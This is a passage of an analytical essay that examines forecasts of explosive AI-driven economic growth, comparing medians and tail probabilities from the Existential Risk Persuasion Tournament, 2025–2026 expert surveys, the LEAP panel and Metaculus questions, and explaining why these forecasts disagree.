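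The AI experts' figure has much weaker support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts gave a 25 percent chance of such growth and superforecasters 2 to 3 percent, and he called this one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament. In Hadshar's table, the 25 percent is the median of five people's answers. Even if those five had been a random sample of AI experts, there would have been a 6 percent chance that the median for all AI experts fell outside the range of their answers. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5 percent, close to the superforecasters' 3 percent.

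The lower median in the survey does not show that AI experts changed their minds after the tournament. At least 18 of the 23 experts in the survey were not among the five in the table, so the median could have dropped without anyone changing an answer. Nor are the medians evidence that experts became more sceptical about growth because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, while the survey was open. More people answered the survey, but they were unpaid and answered alone, so there is no other strong reason to prefer its 5 percent to the tournament's 25 percent.

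Medians also hide disagreement within a group. If five forecasters answer 1, 2, 3, 20 and 50 percent, their median is 3 percent and their average is about 15 percent. The superforecasters' median of 3 percent means that at least half of them thought growth above 15 percent very unlikely, but a sizeable minority may have taken it seriously.

Small probabilities are hard to express, too. The institute asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 percent. After the same people saw a list of rare events with known probabilities, their median was one in 30 million. In a follow-up with a different list, several people picked the lowest number on it, which suggests they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. As of 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters. They have far more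 practice with probabilities, but I would not read much into the difference between 2.75 and, say, 1 percent.

### The same event under two names

The survey also asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which annual world output exceeds 115 percent of its earlier peak. This is the growth question under another name with a deadline 30 years earlier, so nobody should give it a higher probability. Yet all three groups had higher medians for 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 3.8 percent for 2070 and 3 percent for 2100, the experts' were 16 and 10 percent, and the AI experts' were 15 and 5 percent.

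These medians are impossible if the same people answered both questions and each person was coherent. Among the 23 AI experts, a median of 5 percent for 2100 means that at least 12 answered 5 percent or less, and a median of 15 percent for 2070 means that at least 12 answered 15 percent or more. Since 12 and 12 make more than 23, at least one person must have done both. There were probably several, because a single incoherent person could produce these medians only if nobody else gave an answer between 5 and 15 percent.

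The answers contradict each other only if the same people answered both questions. They very likely did, since each group has the same number of respondents for both. Hadshar also treats the answers as inconsistent. The contradiction is slight for the superforecasters, and a few people rounding differently could account for it. The gap among AI experts is threefold and needs a better explanation.

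The most likely explanation is that many experts responded to the words "transformative AI" and paid less attention to the definition. Their 15 percent for transformative AI is much closer to the 20 percent they gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 than to the 5 percent they gave for growth. The superforecasters' answer for transformative AI is close to their answer for growth and far below their 13 percent for AGI, as expected if they were thinking about GDP. However, the AI experts did distinguish between the two terms. They put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent if AGI arrived by 2070 and at 3 percent if transformative AI did.

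Naming a cause can also make an event easier to imagine. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Readers asked only about 15 percent growth think of a century of growth at 3 percent, but if the question first mentions "transformative AI", they can picture a way for the growth to happen.

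Question format affected answers elsewhere in the survey. About 26 percent of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50 percent, but 38 percent agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years. Among experts, the shares were 36 and 61 percent. The second question covered two more years, but that can hardly explain differences this large.

Depending on whether they want a low or a high number, people can therefore quote the tournament's AI experts as giving the same economic event a 5 percent chance by 2100, or a 15 percent chance by 2070 or 25 percent by 2100.

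### AGI without a boom

The superforecasters expected AI to advance. One tournament question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Their median probability was 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. They also expected that by about 2060 an AI system would be able to pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, solve interview-level programming problems and meet two other criteria. They nonetheless gave only a 2.75 percent chance to a single year of 15 percent growth.

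Most superforecasters probably did not expect AGI to bring such growth, and the medians nearly prove it. At least half of them put the chance of 15 percent growth at 2.75 percent or less. Anyone in that half who gave AGI more than a 5.5 percent chance must have thought that such growth would probably not happen by 2100 even with AGI. Few superforecasters can have given AGI a chance of 5.5 percent or less, since the median was 75 percent. Metaculus users, by contrast, later gave a 58 percent chance of growth twice as fast within 15 years of human-level AI.

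It is tempting to go further and divide 2.75 by 75, which gives a 3.7 percent chance of explosive growth if AGI arrives. But the medians don't support that calculation. Imagine three forecasters:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2100 | 15% year by 2100 | Highest possible chance of a 15% year, given AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 1% | 1.3% |
| B | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| C | 20% | 3% | 15% |

Their medians are 75 percent for AGI and 3 percent for growth. Dividing the second by the first gives a 4 percent chance of growth after AGI, which none of the three believes, because the two medians come from different people. In the XPT, the number of respondents also differed, with 27 to 32 superforecasters answering on AGI and 34 on growth. Only asking forecasters directly about growth after AGI would have shown how likely they thought it was.

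The comparison also depends on how AGI is defined. The survey defined it as AI that is cheap and can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The superforecasters gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, less than the 20.5 percent they had given to Bostrom affirming by 2050 that AGI exists. They evidently thought he could do so decades before machines could replace workers cheaply. A superforecaster who held both median survey answers for 2070, 13 percent for AGI and 3.8 percent for 15 percent growth, could have put the chance of such growth given AGI as high as 29 percent. This figure describes a hypothetical individual and is not a group forecast, but it suggests that the contrast between 75 and 2.75 percent exaggerates how little these forecasters expected from fully automated labour.

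Forecasts built from models show a similar gap. Hadshar fed some of the superforecasters' answers into Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gave a probability of about 35 percent by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* did the same with a model from the research group Epoch and got more than 50 percent by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8 percent chance by that date. These results can differ without contradiction because the models use different definitions and forecasters can reject a model's assumptions while supplying some of its inputs, so the model results should not be presented as what superforecasters believe.

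Fear of catastrophe doesn't explain the low growth forecast either, because the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38 percent.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about growth. AI experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. Karger thinks they differed more about growth because superforecasters expected society to adopt new abilities gradually and under regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy so far gives no simple reason to side with either.

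## What the expert surveys of 2025 and 2026 imply about very high growth

The XPT asked directly for the chance of a year with 15 percent growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer surveys ask how fast people expect the US economy to grow and what range they consider plausible, so readers have to infer the probability of very high growth. The published answers imply about a 1 percent chance that growth averages more than 10 percent a year in the late 2040s, though the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The answers only loosely limit the chance of a single explosive year.

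### How Karger and colleagues asked about growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for well-argued explanations, but nobody earned anything for accuracy.

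About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts the organisers contacted completed the survey. The economists who responded were less experienced and more often European than those who didn't, so the analysis gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This weighting lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0 to 3.5 percent.

Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of how widely people use it. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and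 can finish years of research in months or days.

They then forecast average yearly growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave a middle estimate, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile, once for their overall view and once assuming rapid progress. Someone whose 90th percentile is 7 percent sees a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 percent. For the other two scenarios, they gave only a middle estimate.

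The median overall forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5 percent for economists and superforecasters and 3.0 percent for AI experts. For the same period, the table shows the answers that are more informative about the tail.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | 90th percentile, overall | Median forecast if progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
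| Economists | 14.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

### From percentiles to a tail probability

Imagine an economist whose answers all match her group's figures. She gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and, if it happens, gives growth above 7 percent a 10 percent chance:

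0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014

Rapid progress therefore adds 1.4 percentage points to her probability of growth above 7 percent. The same calculation gives 1.3 points for superforecasters and 1.6 points for AI experts, although the AI experts' figure is for growth above 9.3 percent.

The 1.4 points are a minimum, because growth could also exceed 7 percent after slow or moderate progress. Nobody gave a high figure for those scenarios, but the economist sees a 10 percent chance overall of growth above 5 percent, so her chance of growth above 7 percent cannot be higher than that. Her answers therefore imply a chance between 1.4 and 10 percent.

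Her forecast allows for fast growth even without rapid AI progress by 2030. If rapid progress does happen, her median growth estimate is 3.5 percent, so her chance of growth above 5 percent is at most one half. This accounts for at most 7 of the 10 percentage points. At least 3 must come from scenarios where AI improves more slowly until 2030, which is reasonable because AI then has another 14 years to improve before the forecast period begins.

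Estimating the chance of explosive growth from the 7 percent figure requires a guess about the shape of the tail. Suppose the economist's beliefs about growth after rapid progress follow a bell curve with a median of 3.5 percent and a 90th percentile of 7 percent. She would then put the chance of growth averaging over 15 percent at about 1 in 80,000. If the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve instead, which stretches the upper tail, the chance is about 1 in 280. The three figures she gave are even consistent with a 10 percent chance of growth above 15 percent.

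### What the spread of individual answers adds

The range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent combines medians taken separately for each percentile, so it may not match any one respondent's answers. A second method fits a bell curve to each person's three figures and averages the curves. This keeps the unusual answers that a median discards, and it raises the economists' 90th percentile, assuming rapid progress, from 7.0 to 8.4 percent. It also gives a probability that growth will average more than 10 percent in the late 2040s.

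| Group | Chance of growth above 10%, overall | Chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The overall figures are probably too low. About a quarter of the AI experts gave an overall 90th percentile of 10 percent or more, so each of them saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast. Even if the other three quarters thought it impossible, the group's average would be about 2.5 percent, not 1.4. The superforecasters' figures are also inconsistent. Multiplying their 12.6 percent for rapid progress by 5.6 percent gives 0.7 percent from that scenario alone, more than the 0.4 percent in the table for all scenarios combined.

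The bell curves are the most likely cause. If a person expects ordinary growth but sees a small chance of a boom, their beliefs are skewed towards high growth, and a symmetrical curve understates the chance of a boom. Some respondents may also have given an overall range that didn't allow for the boom they described under rapid progress.

The paper doesn't report how many people gave forecasts above 15 percent, but it does report quartiles. In forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress, the top quarter of economists gave 90th percentiles of at least 10 percent, the top quarter of superforecasters at least 11.9 percent, and the top quarter of AI experts at least 15.9 percent. A quarter of the AI experts also gave 50th percentiles of at least 10 percent, so under that assumption they thought double-digit growth at least as likely as not.

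This sets a lower bound on the AI experts' mean probability that growth will average over 15 percent. If a quarter of them give such growth at least a 10 percent chance in the event of rapid progress, the group's mean probability in that event is at least 2.5 percent. Multiplying this by the 16 percent chance of rapid progress gives a lower bound of 0.4 percent. The actual mean could be several times higher, because the lower bound assumes that the other three quarters gave such growth no chance.

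Karger and colleagues write that no group forecasts anything close to a tenfold acceleration, to around 30 percent. That is true of the medians, but the survey process also discouraged such answers. The organisers emailed experts and superforecasters whose middle estimates looked odd and asked them to check for mistakes. A growth forecast above 30 percent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, was one reason for an email. Nobody had to change an answer, and the organisers did not discard forecasts for being high. After all the checks and exclusions, the superforecasters' median for the late 2040s under rapid progress was 4.0 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

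The forecasting page also displayed a chart of past growth, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. One superforecaster expected that by 2050 AI would do practically any task cheaply and only the laws of physics would limit growth, but forecast 10.4 percent by roughly doubling the US average for 1949–1969. Economists had a better reason for caution. Karger and colleagues report that several of them cited the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy.

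### Why this is not the chance of a 15 percent year

The survey asked about five-year averages, which can hide one year of very high growth. A 15 percent year followed by four years at 3.5 percent, the economists' median after rapid progress, would average 5.7 percent, well within their range of 1.0 to 7.0 percent. Growth can also average 7 percent for five years without reaching 15 percent in any of them. The 1.4 percentage points are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the XPT question.

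For the late 2040s, the economists' forecasts do roughly limit the probability of a year with 15 percent growth: it is unlikely to be much above 10 percent. One such year and four ordinary ones would average 4.9 percent, almost exactly the economists' overall 90th percentile. An economist who gave such a year a 30 percent chance would have needed a higher 90th percentile, unless she also expected poor growth in the surrounding years.

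The XPT question covered about fifteen five-year periods, and this survey asked about two of them. Almost nobody expected a boom in the first, 2025–2029. A forecaster who expects a boom in the 2030s, followed by slower growth once companies have adopted AI everywhere, could forecast ordinary growth for both periods and still think a year of 15 percent growth this century is almost certain. The survey also asked about the United States, not the world.

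For these reasons, the new survey neither contradicts the 25 percent that five AI experts gave in the XPT nor confirms the superforecasters' 3 percent.

### The same questions in LEAP

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its members include more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers. In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shortened version of the growth survey.

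Respondents to this survey were somewhat more open to fast growth. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with a median of 10 percent and an average of 14 percent in the other survey. Among 126 AI experts from industry and policy, the median chance was 23 percent. If progress was rapid, these experts' median forecast was 6.0 percent growth, and their median 90th percentile was 10.1 percent. Multiplying the 23 percent chance of rapid progress by the 10 percent chance of exceeding that percentile adds 2.3 percentage points to the probability of growth above 10.1 percent.

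The two surveys may not have covered the same years. Karger and colleagues compare LEAP's figures with their own for 2045 to 2050. But Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who answered both surveys and wrote about them in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), recalls that LEAP's question covered average growth from 2030 to 2050. If he is right, LEAP's answers imply much more total growth than the comparison suggests. Growth of 10.1 percent a year raises output by 62 percent in five years, but makes it almost seven times as large in twenty.

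In its first survey, LEAP also asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The median expert expected an effect like that of electricity or the car, and the experts gave a 32 percent chance to one at least as large as that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. (LEAP repeated the question a year later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).) The 32 percent is not necessarily a forecast of transformative AI in Cotra's sense. The printing press changed society without any visible jump in output, and the Industrial Revolution took more than a century to raise growth tenfold, so an expert could expect an effect of that size by 2040 and still expect 3 percent growth.

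### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, said that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030. Within days, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question made respondents choose among just three scenarios. It asked which one would match reality best, so choosing "rapid" meant only that the world would look more like that scenario than like the other two. The institute had reported the 23 percent as the chance of the scenario itself. It quickly accepted this point, as Bouchard acknowledges in a comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

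That post deals with a second problem. LEAP had asked what percentage of its members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The answers are forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who was certain that the members would split 28, 49 and 23 percent would answer 23 percent for rapid progress while giving it no chance of coming first.

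A scenario's chance of winning can also be much higher than its expected share of the votes, because with three options just over a third of the votes can be enough to win. An expected share of 23 percent is therefore compatible with any chance of winning from zero to almost 70 percent. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the members to choose the rapid scenario.

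A researcher at the institute defended the three options. He thought the members could understand that "best matching" covered futures slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. But he said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities and that he would not use it to judge them. Explosive growth is one of those possibilities, so the same caution applies to any tail probability built on these scenarios.

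Karger and colleagues asked how likely each scenario was to be a panel's most common choice, so their 14 percent is a real probability, but only of the scenario being judged the closest of the three. They also showed respondents LEAP's early results, including an average vote share of 22.3 percent for rapid progress, which may have influenced the answers.

The dispute over the likelihood of rapid AI progress has little effect on the probability of very high growth. If the economists had given rapid progress a 23 percent chance instead of 14, that scenario would contribute 2.3 percentage points to the probability of growth above 7 percent instead of 1.4. Even if they had been certain of rapid progress, their typical probability of such growth would be 10 percent. Most of the doubt is about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and the economists also disagreed more about this than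 about the pace of AI progress.

### A forecast of 32 percent a year

McCluskey no longer has his answers to the survey by Karger and colleagues, but he published his answers to LEAP. He gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance, moderate progress 48 percent and slow progress 3 percent. He forecast US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11 percent and a 90th percentile of 85 percent.

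Twenty years of 32 percent annual growth would make the economy about 258 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at the superforecasters' median of 2.5 percent. Even McCluskey's low figure implies an eightfold increase, and the world economy took about six decades after 1962 to grow that much. His median also implies at least even odds that growth will reach 32 percent in at least one year.

The group's median does not reflect any of this, and would be the same if he had answered 4 percent. Even the group's average would have been only 3.0 percent if the other 53 superforecasters had all answered 2.5 percent.

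Like Davidson, McCluskey compares AI workers to a growing population, and he expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s. After that, the limit on growth is something like how fast factories can build robots, and manufacturing can expand by much more than 20 percent a year. He also doubts that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies, because AI could start new companies, staffed mostly by AI, that would drive the old ones out of business.

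On McCluskey's view, the scenarios for 2030 hardly matter, because moderate instead of rapid progress would delay the replacement of human labour by only a couple of years, and 2050 would be unrecognisable either way. Multiplying the chance of rapid progress by the chance of a boom would miss about half of the probability he gives to very high growth.

He suggests that other respondents may have assumed that AI would stop improving soon after 2030. He also suspects that the AI experts were unrepresentative, because only 30 of roughly 2,200 people invited from industry took part, and those who saw AI changing their own work fastest may have been too busy. The low response rate is a serious weakness, but his evidence that the missing experts expect much faster growth is his own impression of what AI experts believe. LEAP's larger group of AI experts gave a median forecast of 6.0 percent growth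 after rapid AI progress, close to the 5.3 percent in the smaller survey. The same institute recruited both groups, so their agreement only modestly supports the lower numbers.

The weakest part of McCluskey's forecast is how long he expects very high growth to last. One economist in the survey argued that growth would be fastest while companies were adopting AI and would fall back once they had finished. McCluskey finds a return to twentieth-century rates implausible, because AI would have removed the shortage of labour that kept growth slow. That is an argument against growth falling back to 3 percent, but it doesn't explain why growth should average 32 percent for two decades when land, energy or regulation could become the next constraint. His view can at least be tested early, since he thinks it about as likely as not that AI's effects on the whole economy will be obvious by early 2030.

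## Metaculus forecasts and whether they agree with one another

Metaculus has questions directly about single years of very high growth, unlike the surveys of 2025 and 2026. Its users also take such growth much more seriously than most people in those surveys. But the site has no single forecast of explosive growth. In autumn 2025, one question implied a chance of about 35 percent that world output would grow by 30 percent in some year before 2043, while another gave about 15 percent for almost exactly the same event.

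### How Metaculus combines forecasts

A forecast on Metaculus stands until its author changes or withdraws it. Metaculus bases the community prediction on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It takes each user's latest forecast, ranks them all from oldest to newest, and gives the nth forecast this weight:

weight ∝ e^√n

On a question with 92 forecasters, the newest dozen forecasts have about half of the total weight. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so a forecast from 2020 loses influence when other people update. If everybody stops forecasting on a question, its community prediction stays where it was.

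The median forecast can also move without anyone changing their mind. In a simplified example from Metaculus's FAQ, three users forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent, so the median is 60 percent. When the user who forecast 60 percent withdraws, the median drops to 50 percent.

Metaculus uses the weighted median for yes-or-no questions. If the answer is a date or an amount, each user draws a probability curve, and the site averages the curves using the same weights. Extreme views held by a minority move an average much more than a median.

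This procedure doesn't ensure that the answers to separate questions agree. Even when Metaculus lists several outcomes on one page and only one can happen, their probabilities don't have to add up to 100 percent.

### Why users have little reason to update

When a question resolves, users receive a score based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the "baseline" score that Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes works out as

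score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is that probability. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. Somebody who says 80 percent gets 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. This is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that people maximise their expected score by entering what they really believe.

The rule also heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens, which is one reason Metaculus uses it. A user who gave such an event 1 percent would lose 564 points, and one who gave it 0.1 percent would lose 897.

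Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open, so leaving an outdated forecast in place for a year has little effect on the score for a distant question. The question on whether Bryan Caplan will win his bet against 30 percent growth opened in March 2024 and closes at the end of 2042, so a forecast that stands for a year counts for about a nineteenth of the result. If a user entered a 15 percent probability of such growth and now believes the probability is 30 percent, leaving the old forecast up for another year lowers her expected score by half a point, and she will not see the loss until 2043.

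She has no money at stake either. The question belongs to a series that Metaculus created about Caplan's bets, and such series have leaderboards but no prizes or medals.

Some questions close long before their answer is due. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020) covers the period up to 2050, but users have to stop forecasting at the start of 2030. On the question about growth five years after AGI, they can forecast until January 2036. In February 2026, the site's median date for AGI was April 2033. If AGI arrives then, users will have to stop more than two years before they can know the answer.

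People do update their predictions for other reasons, such as being interested in the subject or wanting a good public record. Still, the forecast displayed today can be based largely on predictions that people haven't reconsidered for years.

### The main growth questions

The table shows forecasts from June 4, 2026, except for three questions whose latest available figures are older. The June figures appear beside two other questions: Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, which is about computing power, and Barnett's question about growth in 2030.

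| Question | Community prediction | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will world GDP first exceed 130% of its earlier peak? | October 2059 | 114 | February 2026 |
| Will output double over four years before 2050? | 40% | 94 | June 2026 |
| Will there be a 30% year within 15 years of human-level AI? | 58% | 174 | October 2025 |
| How long after AGI will GDP first be 25% above its earlier peak? | 5.05 years | 67 | June 2026 |
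| How fast will the world economy grow five years after AGI? | 6.01% | 35 | June 2026 |
| When will ten-year average growth first exceed 6%? | January 2053 | 37 | June 2026 |
| What will be the highest growth in any year this century? | 11.3% | 52 | June 2026 |
| Will there be a 30% year by 2043, so that Caplan loses his bet? | 15% | 43 | November 2025 |
| When will we have transformative AI? | June 2039 | 174 | June 2026 |

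Small changes in participation can move these forecasts a lot. By July 2026, two more people had answered Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, and the forecast had dropped from 5.05 to 3.35 years. The four-year doubling forecast rose from 34 to 43 percent between December 2024 and October 2025, while the number of forecasters went from 91 to 92.

The median forecast on that question is especially unstable because users disagree so widely that a few updates can move it a lot. In December 2024, according to Metaculus, a quarter of the weighted forecasts were at 5 percent or below and another quarter were at 50 percent or above.

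### Two forecasts for 2043

The question about when GDP will first exceed 130 percent of its earlier peak, called the date question below, can be compared directly with the Caplan question. In late October 2025, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020) showed the users' combined forecast for the date question, which put the chance of such growth at 25 percent by December 2035, 50 percent by January 2055 and 75 percent by 2123.

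The probability for January 2043 must lie between those two. If the hazard rate (the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not already) is constant between the two dates, the probability is about 35 percent. But in November 2024, the 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, which leaves 15 percent for growth.

Differences in the rules can explain very little of this. Both questions count a single year and use the same threshold of 130 percent relative to the earlier peak. The Caplan question resolves on January 1, 2043, before any agency will have published full figures for 2042, so growth in that last year might not count. But losing a year lowers the probability on the date question's curve by only 1.4 percentage points. The deadline would have to be earlier than December 2035 for that probability to fall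 to 15 percent.

Averaging the curves explains a little more. In December 2024, when the Caplan median was also 85 percent, the middle half of the forecasts put the probability of explosive growth between 8 and 25 percent. If the most optimistic quarter averaged 50 percent, the overall mean would be about 21 percent. For the mean to reach 35 percent, nearly everyone in that quarter would have to be certain of explosive growth. Averaging can also lower a forecast. On Barnett's question about human-level AI, the mean in October 2024 was 51.7 percent, below the median of 57 percent.

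Stale forecasts look like a poor explanation. Six more people had answered the Caplan question by November 2025 than by December 2024. Because newer forecasts get more weight, those made during that period had at least 43 percent of the total. If most of them had been far above 15 percent, the median would probably have moved. Forecasts on the date question were not stale either, since its median shifted by more than four years between July and October 2025.

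Differences in who answered the two questions could explain the whole gap. Suppose all 43 people on the Caplan question also answered the date question, and again gave explosive growth a 15 percent chance by 2043. Ignoring the recency weights, the other 71 would then need to average about 47 percent for the overall forecast to be 35 percent. That is high but quite possible, and close to Manifold's 45 percent for the same deadline. Without the individual forecasts, nobody can tell how much the two groups overlap.

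The wording may also have affected the forecasts. The phrase "In which year will" may have led forecasters to imagine the event and then choose a date, and those who think it will never happen have to put their probability beyond the end of the scale. Many evidently did, since a quarter of the combined probability falls after 2123. "Will Bryan Caplan win his bet" focuses on Caplan, whom Metaculus introduced as having won every bet for nearly two decades. That record is relevant to whether he chooses his bets well, but it is almost no evidence about AI.

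The forecasts therefore probably differ mainly because different people answered and the questions were worded differently, and to a small extent because of averaging. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users gave 30 percent growth by 2043 roughly a 15 to 35 percent chance, depending on how the question was asked and who answered.

Kiely's question offers some support for the higher number. Its forecast of a four-year doubling before 2050 was 43 percent, and the date question implied a 44 percent chance of a year of 30 percent growth by the same deadline. The events are different but about equally extreme. Someone who accepted both the Caplan forecast and Kiely's would have to think that the yearly chance of extreme growth will be about 1 percent until 2043 and then jump to almost 6 percent.

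### A second test, over the whole century

The forecast for the highest growth in any year of this century suggests the opposite. If output exceeds its earlier peak by 30 percent, it must also be at least 30 percent above the previous year's output. So if the date question has a 30 percent chance of resolving yes by 2100, there must be at least a 30 percent chance that the highest annual growth this century reaches 30 percent.

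The forecasts violate this rule by a wide margin. In autumn 2025, the median for the century's maximum was 11.2 percent, so users gave growth of 30 percent less than an even chance. On the date question, users gave it an even chance by 2055 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. By August 2026, the upper quartile on Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* was 28.9 percent, which implies a chance of just under one in four for a 30 percent year.

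Here Metaculus averages people's curves for both questions, so the difference between medians and averages cannot explain the gap. A difference in who answered could explain it only if the forecasters disagreed enormously. If all 52 people who answered the question about the maximum had also answered the date question, and had given 30 percent growth a one-in-four chance there too, the other 62 people who answered the date question would have had to be practically certain of it. Either few people answered both questions or some of those who did contradicted themselves, as some AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament apparently did when the same event appeared under two names.

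People probably start from the familiar 3 percent and adjust upwards when choosing a growth rate, whereas those choosing a date are already considering 30 percent growth.

The upper part of the maximum-growth curve is also much less stable than its middle. In February 2025, with 46 forecasters, the median was 11.5 percent but the upper quartile was 76.1 percent, according to Metaculus. The combined curve gave a 5.8 percent chance of growth above 10,000 percent in a year, which would make the economy more than a hundred times larger. Tail probabilities taken from the curve depend heavily on a few people's opinions about growth that is very hard to imagine.

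The forecasts on the two questions suggest different ideas of how growth might accelerate. On the maximum-growth question, users in August 2026 put half of their probability between 7.2 and 28.9 percent, so they thought a moderate acceleration quite likely. The forecast on the date question fits a more abrupt acceleration when compared with the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020).

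In June 2025, the median date for that average was December 2052, with quartiles in 2037 and 2123. The date question had very similar dates a few months later, although a ten-year average above 6 percent is much easier to reach. A single year of 30 percent growth would be enough if growth averaged 3.6 percent in the other nine years, and so would a decade of steady 7 percent growth, with no explosion at all. People who give both outcomes nearly the same dates must think that growth will either explode or never get far above normal.

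### Reading the conditional questions

The 58 percent for a 30 percent year after human-level AI assumes that such AI arrives, and it has no calendar deadline. To turn it into a probability for a particular year, the reader needs to know how likely the AI is to arrive by each date and how soon growth follows:

P(growth by 2043) = Σ P(AI arrives in year t) × P(growth by 2043, given AI in year t)

This sum leaves out growth without human-level AI, which would add a little. The forecast doesn't specify how the 58 percent is spread over the 15 years. If the hazard rate is the same throughout, it must be 5.6 percent a year, which gives these results:

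| Human-level AI arrives at the start of | Years left before 2043 | Chance of a 30% year by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15 | 58% |
| 2033 | 10 | 44% |
| 2038 | 5 | 25% |
| 2043 or later | 0 | 0% |

If all four arrival dates are equally likely, the chance of explosive growth by 2043 is 32 percent, close to what the date question implied. But if companies need ten years to build enough robots and power stations, most of the 58 percent falls near the end of the period, and the chance by 2043 could easily be 15 percent. A person can therefore agree with both the conditional forecast and the Caplan forecast if they expect AI to arrive late or to take a long time to affect output.

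The definition of human-level AI also matters. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of pages about AI, Metaculus's main AGI question requires, among other things, a single software system that has general robotic abilities and can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test using text, images and sound. The system has to pass the Turing test only once. It could meet such criteria while still being too expensive to replace many workers, and growth might not speed up for years.

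The forecasts of the gap between AGI and fast growth seem to contradict the date question even more sharply than the Caplan forecast does. According to Longterm Wiki, the median date for AGI among about 1,800 forecasters was April 2033 on February 26, 2026. The median forecast for the time from AGI until GDP first reached 25 percent above its earlier peak was 4.07 years. Adding the two gives spring 2037, but the forecast on the date question that day was October 2059. Medians can't generally be added this way, and 25 percent is a slightly lower threshold than 30, but neither point explains a 22-year difference.

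Most of the difference disappears if people answer the gap question as though the growth will eventually come. Someone who thinks it never will has no obvious number of years to enter. The date question includes futures without explosive growth, which push its median later. Its curve in February 2026 implied a probability of about two thirds that the growth would come before 2101. Counting only the futures in which it does, the median date is about 2044. That is still seven years later than 2037, but different forecasters and definitions could easily account for this.

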